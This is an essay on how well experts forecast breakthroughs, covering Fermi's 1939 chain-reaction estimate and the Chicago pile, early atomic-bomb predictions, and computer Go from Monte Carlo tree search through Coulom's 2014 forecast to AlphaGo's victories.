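To measure k without building a full reactor, Fermi's group stacked a smaller pile of graphite and uranium, put a neutron source at the bottom, and recorded how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. The faster they thin out, the lower k is. The first such pile, at Columbia in 1941, gave a k of 0.87 for an infinitely large lattice, so a reactor built that way could not have worked at any size.

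The later gains came largely from cleaner materials. A few parts per million of some impurities can absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction, and before the war nobody had made pure enough graphite in quantity. Up to 1940, the United States had produced only a few grams of uranium metal. By the summer of 1942, a test pile had reached a reproduction factor of 1.007, the first value above 1. The lattices that went into the reactor measured 1.039 with uranium oxide and 1.067 with metal, although only about six tons of metal were available. Fermi thought obtaining pure enough material was probably the greatest single difficulty in the whole development.

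The group built the reactor in layers under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and each morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it:

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 42 |
| 36 | 470 |
| 51 | 4,400 |
| 54 | 12,400 |
| 57 | No limit: the reaction sustained itself |

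Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The result fell steadily as layers were added and extrapolated to zero at about the 56th, where the reaction would become self-sustaining. The group stopped at the 57th. They had planned a sphere and enclosed the pile in a tent of balloon cloth in case they had to pump out the air to save neutrons. They didn't have to complete the sphere or pump out the air, because the lattices turned out slightly better than the test piles had indicated.

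On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team withdrew the cadmium strips that had been suppressing the reaction. With all of them out, k for the actual pile, allowing for the neutrons that escaped, was about 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled roughly every minute until a safety device stopped the reaction at about half a watt. By then Fermi could forecast the outcome to within a layer of bricks, because he was extrapolating a curve he had measured rather than guessing at an unknown quantity.

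### Was ten percent too low?

The case for a higher figure starts with counting neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones to hold together. Suppose uranium-238, with 92 protons and 146 neutrons, splits into barium and krypton, whose 56 and 36 protons account for all 92. The heaviest stable forms of those elements, barium-138 and krypton-86, have 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 in total, so the fragments have 14 too many, plus the one that caused the split. The fragments also have excess energy, so it would be surprising if they released none of the surplus neutrons.

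Szilard and Zinn used this argument to introduce their result, although by then they knew the answer. Others also saw the point quickly. Luis Alvarez remembered that Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first "proved" that fission was impossible, then saw the evidence and within minutes suggested that neutrons should accompany fission. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook on 26 January that secondary neutrons, "if emitted", would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. The notebook is better evidence than any later memory, and in it Dunning treated the emission of neutrons as an open question.

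A neutron inside a fragment's nucleus can turn into a proton and emit an electron. Fragments get rid of most of their surplus neutrons this way, often over seconds or days, so the number that come out free cannot be inferred from the surplus. That number is only about 2.5 per fission, and nobody in January 1939 could calculate it from theory. The counting argument made it likely that some neutrons would come out, but a chain reaction in the pile that Fermi eventually built required about 2.4 or more per fission.

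Frisch doubted for a different reason. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch reasoned that if one were possible, the world's uranium deposits would already have exploded. Their survival shows that ordinary ore does not react, but it is little evidence about purified uranium in a carefully chosen moderator. In 1972 French researchers discovered that a deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, had in fact sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained more uranium-235.

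Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known attack on Fermi's figure in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He wrote that, as far as he knew, there was "no physical reason whatsoever" to give a chain reaction only ten percent. He argued that a chain reaction was the default projection from what physicists already knew, and that its impossibility would have meant some new physical fact. The lack of an experimental demonstration was not evidence against it, he said, because nobody should have expected one yet even if the reaction was possible. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi was trying to appear soberly skeptical, and would have said one percent had he foreseen Rabi's reply.

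The point about missing demonstrations is sound, but the point about new facts is much weaker, because physicists needed a new fact to rule out a chain reaction just as they did to establish one. They did not know how many neutrons fission releases, or how often uranium absorbs a neutron without splitting, and slightly less favorable values would have fit everything they knew equally well. Uranium-238, for example, releases neutrons when fast neutrons split it, but it cannot sustain a chain reaction because its neutrons slow down and get captured first. Thorium, the other abundant heavy element, also splits only with fast neutrons, which left uranium-235 as the only abundant isotope that could sustain a chain reaction.

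Yudkowsky accepted much of this later the same year. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* he conceded that every practical route to nuclear weapons may have depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235, and that Fermi's estimate might therefore have been justifiable. He still could not see why it should be ten percent rather than two or fifty. The concession shows that the chain reaction was less certain to work than it looks today, but it does not explain Fermi's reasoning, because Bohr identified uranium-235 only after the conversation.

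Even if uranium in graphite had produced too few neutrons, a chain reaction might still have been possible. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, and uranium with extra uranium-235 produces more. A forecaster who counted only the most obvious arrangement would therefore have set the chance too low. But nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale except those of hydrogen, and heavy water was extremely scarce, so those routes added less to the estimate than they would now.

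Thomson's even chance is a rough comparison for Fermi's ten percent. Thomson gave it after experiments had detected the neutrons and after reading a French paper that overstated their number. His estimate was for a power source, which requires more than a chain reaction, so he may have given the reaction alone a higher chance. If a capable physicist gave about fifty percent with that much encouraging evidence, ten percent in January does not look absurd, though twenty or thirty would have been easier to defend.

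Whether Fermi's ten percent was reasonable depends on what he doubted. If he doubted that there would be enough neutrons, as Weart describes it, ten percent was low but reasonable. If he thought fission would probably release none at all, his estimate was poor, because the counting argument was available and suggested that some would be released. Szilard's wording fits the second reading, since it applies "remote possibility" to the neutrons and "of course" to the chain reaction that would follow. The version that Yudkowsky quotes, from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, has "of course perhaps", which applies the doubt to both steps. One word in someone else's recollection is not enough to establish what Fermi thought.

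Yudkowsky also wrote that, about two years before the reactor, Fermi had said nuclear energy was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. He gave no source and said the date was from memory. By late 1940, two years before the reactor, Fermi had already measured carbon's absorption, and Columbia had a $40,000 contract to develop his design. Without a source, the remark should not count as a forecast of timing.

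### Forecasts of the bomb

A bomb's chain reaction, unlike a reactor's, must release most of its energy before the material blows itself apart, which leaves no time to slow the neutrons down. It therefore has to run on fast neutrons, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in any quantity of natural uranium. Snell (1985), recalling wartime measurements, reports that uranium metal would need more than twelve times its natural share of uranium-235, or upwards of eight percent, to sustain a fast chain reaction.

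In 1939 opinions about a bomb varied widely, as Badash and colleagues and Weart record:

| | When | View of a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | February | A ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride "might very well blow itself to hell" |
| Szilard | End of March | Probably too heavy for an aeroplane, but a boat could carry it |
| Joliot's group | Spring | Not for many years, if ever |
| Bohr | 16 April | "It would take the entire efforts of a country" |
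| Thomson | April | Far less likely than a power source |
| Rudolf Peierls, Birmingham | June | Negligible chance in ordinary uranium; separating uranium-235 improbable |
| Henry Tizard, British government adviser | September | Impossible to make |

Bohr accepted the physics. At a meeting in Washington later that April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. But he thought it preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough of it, because it is chemically identical to uranium-238 and differs from it in mass by little more than one percent. In Britain, Frederick Lindemann had Winston Churchill write to the air minister with the same advice that Tizard gave. The optimists were not much closer to a design that would work. Oppenheimer's cube would not have exploded if made with natural uranium, and the bombs of 1945 were light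 enough to carry by aeroplane.

Weart judged that the French sceptics, who thought an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, were entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. The same is true of most of the people in the table. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a substantial amount of uranium-235, the two materials that later made bombs possible.

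The first of those routes opened in the spring of 1940. Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of pure uranium-235. They also suggested a way to bring the pieces together without setting them off too early. Separating isotopes was as hard as before, but the estimated quantity was now far smaller. Uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium, so five kilograms requires at least 700 kilograms of ordinary uranium, which a factory could handle. Peierls had called the separation improbable less than a year earlier. He changed his mind because of a calculation that he or several others could have attempted sooner.

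The news spread slowly. In the United States that summer, people commonly guessed that a bomb would need between one and a hundred kilograms of uranium-235. The blog post *Don’t Worry* recounts that *Scientific American* had just published a reassuring article about chain reactions titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen".

The other route used Fermi's own reactor. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper pointing out that uranium-238 becomes uranium-239 when it captures a neutron, then decays in two steps into a new element, later named plutonium. Turner predicted that this element would split as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is chemically different from uranium, chemists could extract it without separating isotopes. Szilard wrote that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this. It meant that a slow chain reaction in natural uranium, which could never explode, could make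 the material for a bomb.

Fermi was slow to take an interest in the bomb. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, reports that when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in the spring of 1941, Fermi had "no interest in atomic bombs" and wanted only to find out whether a pile would work. Byers's dates are not always reliable, since she places the discovery of fission a year late, but her account fits Fermi's habit of working on the next question he could answer by measurement.

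The United States eventually built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. Oak Ridge supplied the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and Hanford the plutonium for the one dropped on Nagasaki. Bohr's estimate of the effort was close to correct, but he wrongly assumed that no country would undertake it.

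## Computer Go up to Coulom's forecast of May 2014

By December 1942 Fermi could use a curve he had measured himself to predict when his reactor would start. Rémi Coulom also had measurements to go on when Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked him in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win at Go without a handicap. Programs had been playing professionals in public for years, and the handicap they needed had fallen from nine stones in 2008 to four. At that average pace, they would have needed no handicap by late 2017. Coulom said maybe ten years, so he expected progress to slow, and he had some grounds for that.

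### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, Black and White place stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. White receives a few bonus points, known as komi, because Black moves first.

A chess program like the one that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and the replies to those. When it can go no deeper, it scores each final position with a formula called the evaluation function, which mostly adds up the value of the pieces. It then works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side picks its best move.

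Chess has about 35 legal moves a turn and Go about 250, so looking four moves ahead means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. For whole games, Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) gives 35^80 sequences in chess, or about 10^123, and 250^150 in Go, or about 10^360.

The size of the game was not the main obstacle, although almost every account of computer Go cites these numbers. Beginners often play on a 9-by-9 board, where Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* pointed out in 2006 that even on this board, chess methods could not produce a program stronger than experienced humans.

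The harder problem was the evaluation function. A queen is worth more than a pawn in nearly every chess position, but all Go stones are alike. Their value depends on which groups will survive, and the players may not settle that for another hundred moves. A player with less territory may also have a stronger position that will make up the difference. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a review by researchers in the field, the best evaluation functions for Go judged positions about as well as a beginner.

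### Measuring strength in stones

Handicaps make strength in Go unusually easy to measure. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. Each rank of difference between two players corresponds to one handicap stone. Professionals have their own ranks, from 1 to 9 dan, which are closer together in strength.

The website computer-go.info lists public games between people and programs, and its *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts them on a single scale. On this scale, three professional ranks equal one stone, a ninth-rank professional equals an amateur 9 dan, and a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones. A program that breaks even with a ninth-rank professional when given a four-stone handicap is therefore about 3.5 stones weaker, or between amateur 5 and 6 dan.

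Go players disagree about how to convey such a gap to outsiders. In *Man vs Machine article in wired* (2014), a forum thread from the week of Levinovitz's article, one player cited a popular saying that a top professional would need four stones to beat a god.

A handicap result can also mislead if the human knows the program too well. In 1997 the program HandTalk took 11 stones and beat two of three Taiwanese trainee professionals. The next year Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur much weaker than the trainees, gave it 17 stones and won because he had studied its blunders. *Computer Go Research* (Müller, 2015) shows a 1998 game in which Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a strong amateur, gave another leading program 29 stones and won by six points. Exploiting a program's known blunders became harder after programs switched to Monte Carlo methods, which made their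 play partly random.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo programs estimate a position's value without an evaluation function. They play random legal moves for both sides from that position until the game ends, when the winner is easy to determine. They repeat this many times and use the share of wins as the estimate. A single random game provides almost no information, but if the position favours Black, Black will win more of the random games. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so an estimate accurate to about 0.01 requires some 10,000 games, according to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007).

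Random games have an obvious flaw. If a move loses to just one of 250 replies, a random opponent will hardly ever find that reply, and the move will look good. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by keeping a record, in the form of a branching tree, of the moves and replies it has tried and how often each led to a win. It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move for each side in turn until it reaches the edge of the tree.
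2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays a random game from that position to the end.
4. Updating: it adds the result to the record of every position along the path.

The best-known scoring rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds on trees:

score = W/N + c × √(ln t / N)

Here N is the number of simulations that began with the move, W is how many of them the side to move won, t is the number of simulations for all the moves in that position, and c is a constant the programmer chooses. The first term is larger for moves that have won more often, and the second is larger for moves with few trials.

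Suppose Black has three possible moves and the program has run 30 simulations, with c set to 1. The win counts come from one of Coulom's slides:

| Move | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 3 of 9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |

The next simulation goes to C, which has won much less often than A but has been tried fewer times. The program adds one of White's replies to the tree and plays a random game from there. If Black loses, C's record becomes 2 of 7 and its score drops to 0.986, so A gets the next simulation. If Black wins, C's score rises to 1.129 and C gets the next simulation again.

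The program applies the same rule to White's replies, counting White's wins. Once it finds the one reply that refutes a move, it tries that reply in more and more of its simulations, and the move's win rate for Black falls. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that the method finds the best move if it runs for long enough, though that can take a very long time.

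When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go* that a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

### Coulom's part in the method

In *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom (2009) credits the earlier use of random games for Go to Bernd Brügmann, whose 1993 program nobody took seriously, and to a group in Paris that took up the idea around 2000. Some of the Paris programs searched in stages and discarded the worst-looking moves after each stage, so they sometimes discarded a good move that had done badly by chance in the random games.

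Coulom began writing Crazy Stone in July 2005 and presented its algorithm in Turin in May 2006. The algorithm grew its search tree one simulation at a time and never ruled a move out completely. He acknowledged a similar algorithm by three other researchers, and most of his own contribution was a way to estimate a position's value from the values of the moves available in it. Averaging the simulations gives too low a value because it includes those of bad moves. Taking the maximum, the value of the best-looking move, gives too high a value because when many moves are tried only a few times each, the one that looks best is often just the luckiest. After 128 simulations, taking the maximum overestimated positions by 37 points on average, while averaging underestimated them by about three. Coulom's blend of the two was off by less than one and a half. UCT followed a few months later with the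 same basic design and a simpler rule for choosing moves.

Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, with 17 points from 20 games. On the full board it scored 2 out of 10, according to Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone*. In his paper from that year, Coulom wrote that for the full board "an approach based on a global tree search does not seem reasonable".

Coulom was right about the program he had, which in its plain form ranked about 30 kyu on the full board, the level of a beginner. Then he added patterns learned from human games, which made the simulations more realistic and let the program concentrate on plausible moves. By November 2007 Crazy Stone ranked 2 kyu on KGS, an online Go server, and was stronger than the older programs. Coulom had underestimated how far his own method could go with better knowledge of the game, much of which he supplied himself.

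By 2014 Coulom had been at or near the top of the field for eight years. Aja Huang, who later helped create AlphaGo, had done research under him. Probably no one outside DeepMind was better placed to answer Levinovitz's question.

### From nine stones to four

The table lists wins by programs over professionals on the full board. The last column converts each handicap into the implied distance from a ninth-rank professional, using the scale described above.

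| Date | Program | Opponent and rank | Handicap | Implied gap in stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 | 9 | 8.8 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 | 8 | 9.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 | 7 | 8.2 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 | 7 | 6.5 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Hayashi Kozo, 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
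| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 | 4 | 3.5 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 | 4 | 3.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 | 4 | 3.5 |

A list of wins alone makes the programs look stronger than they were. MoGo, for example, lost three of its four games against Chou in February 2009. The figure of four stones is more reliable, because in both 2013 and 2014 Crazy Stone and Zen each played the same professional at that handicap, and each time Crazy Stone won and Zen lost. These matches were part of the Densei-sen, in which the two finalists of an annual computer tournament in Tokyo face a professional. Levinovitz's article is about the 2014 edition.

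The programs improved quickly until early 2012. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, settled a $1,000 bet by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. Thirteen months later, in a rerun, he lost 3–1 to Zen. After that the handicap stopped falling, and Crazy Stone improved on KGS only from 5 dan in January 2012 to 6 dan in March 2014. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress over the past few years had been "slower".

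Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* lists the handling of several simultaneous fights among the common weaknesses of programs that use the method. Suppose White wins only if two groups both survive, and each group survives if White answers an attack on it correctly. If White finds the right answer to each attack in 70 percent of simulations, both groups survive in only 49 percent of them, so a won position looks even. The tree search can correct this by finding the right answers, but an opponent can switch back and forth between the fights, which multiplies the sequences the program has to examine.

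More computing power solved only part of the problem. The result of each simulation helps determine where the next one should go, but a machine that runs thousands at once has to start many of them before the others have finished. Even on the 9-by-9 board, where the program Fuego had beaten Chou in an even game in 2009, three professionals beat Zen 6–0 in November 2012. Müller attributed the result to the professionals' ability to read critical sequences more deeply.

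### Extrapolating to an even game

Coulom gave no calculation for his ten years, but we can still ask what he would have got by extending the record in a straight line. Starting from a gap of 3.5 stones in March 2014, the answer depends heavily on which part of the record supplies the slope:

| Basis for the rate | Stones gained per year | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap wins, August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.5 | Summer 2016 |
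| Handicap wins, August 2008 to March 2014 | 0.95 | Late 2017 |
| The same, with Kim's estimate of MoGo's strength | 0.53 | Late 2020 |
| Crazy Stone's KGS rank, 2012 to 2014 | 0.46 | Late 2021 |
| Coulom's answer | 0.35 | 2024 |
| Handicap wins, March 2012 to March 2014 | 0 | Never |

The table includes the third row because a win at nine stones shows only a program's minimum strength. After playing MoGo in 2008, Kim estimated its strength at 2 to 3 dan, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. That is about two stones stronger than the handicap implies. If he was right, the programs improved less between 2008 and 2014, which cuts their estimated average rate of improvement by almost half.

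Coulom's forecast implied slower progress than any of the rates that would ever lead to an even game, but not by much if he gave most weight to the previous two years. His own program had gained one rank in that time and needed three or four more, so he could naturally have estimated eight or ten years.

The most accurate row is the one that leaves out the slowdown. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011, before the slowdown began, and got a crossover in about four years, which was only slightly early. Coulom still had reason not to rely on the trend alone, because the fast rate, projected from March 2012 instead of March 2014, gives an even game in the summer of 2014, when programs still needed four stones. Deep neural networks closed the gap, and Go programmers began to consider them only late in 2014.

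Extrapolating from steady progress had also failed before. From 1985 to 2000, a Taiwanese foundation ran an annual tournament whose winner could challenge trainee professionals for a prize. Programs won with handicaps of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997, a gain of about a stone a year. At that pace, they would have been playing the trainees without a handicap by about 2008. Instead, they lost all nine games they played at nine stones between 1998 and 2000, and little changed until Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

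By 2014, computer Go had twice improved steadily and then stalled, and a new method had ended the first stall within a couple of years. This was a reason to doubt any extrapolation, including one that predicted slow progress. Coulom's best guess was defensible, but someone who had seen a library of patterns raise a program from 30 kyu to 2 kyu had reason to leave considerable room for an early breakthrough. He may have meant his "maybe" to allow for one.

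### What other forecasters relied on

In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence* reprints the reporter's later recollection of the remark. Hut based his estimate on how badly programs played at the time, when a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat them all within months.

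The original article, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), also argued that the fast, blind search behind Deep Blue was useless for Go. This was largely true of the search methods then in use, but it was no reason to think that programmers would need a hundred years to find a better one. Brügmann had already published the basic idea of a better method in 1993.

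In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) predicted a champion-level machine within ten years, basing his forecast on the intensive search that had worked for his chess computer, Deep Blue. Artificial-intelligence researchers had long looked down on brute force, but Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that Hsu said it had proved itself time and again. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight years and five months after Hsu's article, using much more computing power but a different kind of search.

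Hsu's forecast was also easier to meet than Coulom's, because a win at any time "within ten years" would make it correct. If Coulom had told Levinovitz that a program would win within ten years, people would now cite him as having predicted AlphaGo's success, even though his beliefs about Go might have been exactly the same.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, whose article appeared two months after Levinovitz's, avoided the problem by giving no date. They expected that adding bits of Go knowledge to the random simulations would "eventually" allow programs to match the best humans. Their forecast was correct, but it would also have been correct if the win had come in 2050, so it didn't help readers judge how soon to expect one.

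At a conference of game researchers the following year, shortly before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, Müller asked when a program would play a match against top players. His slide cited a colleague, Simon Lucas, who predicted less than ten years, and added that it might not happen at all. Müller compared Go with shogi and Chinese chess, so he may have meant only that nobody would arrange such a match. He was clearer about the programs' strength, saying that they sometimes beat professionals with a four-stone handicap but lost with three, and that the gap to the best humans was "still large".

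## From Coulom's forecast to AlphaGo's victories, 2014 to 2017

The record Coulom could consult in spring 2014 came from programs written by individuals and small groups. None of the leading programs used a deep neural network, and no large company had publicly assigned a team to Go. Both of these changed within two years, and computer-go.info lists both changes among the reasons the programs later improved.

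A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and changes the weights slightly each time to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. A deep network has many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. In 2012 a deep network made far fewer mistakes at recognising images than earlier methods, and a Go board is much like a small image. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

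The method and the money existed when Coulom made his forecast, but earlier attempts to use neural networks for Go gave him little reason to expect much. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small network to predict the next move in experts' games. It was right 34.6 percent of the time, about as often as Crazy Stone's library of patterns, and it could not play a reasonable game.

### Networks that predict expert moves

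Two groups published much better results in December 2014, seven months after Coulom's forecast. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, described an eight-layer network that predicted 41.1 percent of moves in one collection of games and 44.4 percent in another. Training took about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once.

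They then let the network play by choosing the move it rated most likely, without looking ahead. It won at least 85 percent of its games against GNU Go, a well-known program that did not use Monte Carlo methods, and 12 to 14 percent against the stronger Fuego. They proposed using such a network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search and wrote that the combination had "a strong potential ability to surpass current computer Go programs".

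The other group included Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a larger network and 50 GPUs. Their best version predicted 55 percent of expert moves. Huang, himself a 6-dan amateur, managed about 52 percent on a sample of the same positions. Small gains in accuracy made a large difference to play:

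| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The largest network, without looking ahead, roughly matched MoGo running 100,000 simulations a move, but it won only 11 percent of games against Pachi, a stronger program running the same number of simulations. When Maddison and colleagues added a tree search, the combined program beat the network alone in 87 percent of games. Pachi had beaten the network about as often, so the combined program was probably no stronger than Pachi. That would put the combined program about four ranks below Crazy Stone.

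A Go programmer who read both papers in December 2014 could thus have seen how promising the method was without foreseeing that a professional would lose within a year. The best clue was that bigger networks kept doing better. Clark and Storkey said computing time was their main limit, and Google had far more of it.

Some people did expect fast progress. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage (2016) recalls that Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage adds that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before AlphaGo's win was announced. He also reports that experts on game-playing AI had agreed, at a gathering around the same time, that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

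By the end of 2015 the evidence was much stronger. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), by Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu of Facebook, described a program that combined a neural network with tree search. According to Brundage, the program reached 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. In December Coulom called Facebook's results "very spectacular" and said that combining the two methods would eventually solve Go. Demis Hassabis had hinted that DeepMind would soon announce a surprise. Coulom expected a significant step but thought it unlikely that Google could so quickly produce a program that would beat the top players, although AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui two months earlier.

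### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search that Coulom had helped to invent and added networks to tell it where to look and how to judge what it found. Silver and colleagues trained these networks in three stages:

1. Imitation. A 13-layer "policy network" learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions. Its accuracy reached 57 percent, although the version that played the matches gave up a little accuracy for speed.
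2. Self-play. A copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made the moves it had chosen more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it also beat Pachi in 85 percent.
3. Evaluation. A "value network" learned to estimate from a single position which side would win.

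The value network served as the evaluation function that Go programmers had never managed to write. When it was first trained on human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its error was almost twice as large on new positions as on those it had seen. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which made the two errors nearly equal.

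During a game, the search scored each possible move as

score = Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40 percent and another 2 percent. The first move starts with a bonus 20 times as large. After 19 visits, its bonus equals that of the second move, if the second is still untried, so the search will try the second move if simulations through the first have gone badly.

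When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways and averaged the results. The value network gave an estimate between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. The program also played one fast simulated game to the end. If the network gave 0.2 and the simulated game was a loss (−1), the position scored −0.4. After many simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

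The search worked better with the network trained to imitate humans than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to focus on the single best one.

### What each part added

On one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 percent of games in which it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones. Silver and colleagues expressed strength as an Elo rating, in which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games, or roughly one amateur rank. They then removed parts of the program and measured it again on the same machine:

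| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and simulated games | 2,890 |
| Policy network and simulated games | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and simulated games | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Simulated games only | 1,457 |

Together the two networks added 1,433 points, or about six ranks. The policy network accounts for 959 of those points if it is added first and 813 if it is added after the value network. The value network accounts for the remaining 474 or 620.

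AlphaGo without its value network was close to what Clark and Storkey had publicly proposed, a tree search guided by a move-predicting network. This version beat Crazy Stone in 98 percent of games, so the published idea could overtake every existing program by a wide margin, given a better network and enough hardware. With neither network, AlphaGo won only 5 percent of games against Crazy Stone, even though it ran on a larger machine.

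### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office and played him privately in October 2015. This version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs across many machines. Fan lost the first formal game by two and a half points and resigned the other four. He won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. DeepMind's ratings, based on all ten games, imply that AlphaGo had about a 79 percent chance of winning each game. A player with that chance wins five in a row about three times in ten, so the 5–0 score made the gap in strength look wider than it was.

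DeepMind announced the result and a challenge to Lee Sedol on 27 January 2016. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that she had been "really shocked" when she first heard of the plan. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* reports that Lee Sedol expected to win 4–1 at worst, and that people thought this generous to the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose 2014 article with Müller had given no date for a computer victory, also expected Lee to win and likened AlphaGo to a child prodigy without experience, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

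Both men were judging AlphaGo by its games from October, but it had kept training since then. Its makers did not know how strong it had become either. Chris Maddison, who was by then on the team, told Haikara in a University of Toronto interview that the Fan Hui games were their only measure against a human player. He said internal tests had made them fairly confident, but nobody had expected so much improvement.

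Brundage came closer with a simple calculation. The day before the match, he used the relation between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating to estimate how much the match's longer thinking time would help. He found that the extra time alone would bring the program near Lee's level, at around 3,500 points. He also expected the program to have improved, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

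AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game turned a losing position into a win. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional Go player, studied the move and decided that it should not have worked. But AlphaGo answered it with a fatal mistake, which DeepMind's staff were still trying to understand a day later.

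After the last game, Hassabis (2016) described the result in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* as a milestone reached a decade early. Coulom's program Crazy Stone had also adopted deep learning by May 2016, according to *Rémi Coulom*, a page on a chess-programming site.

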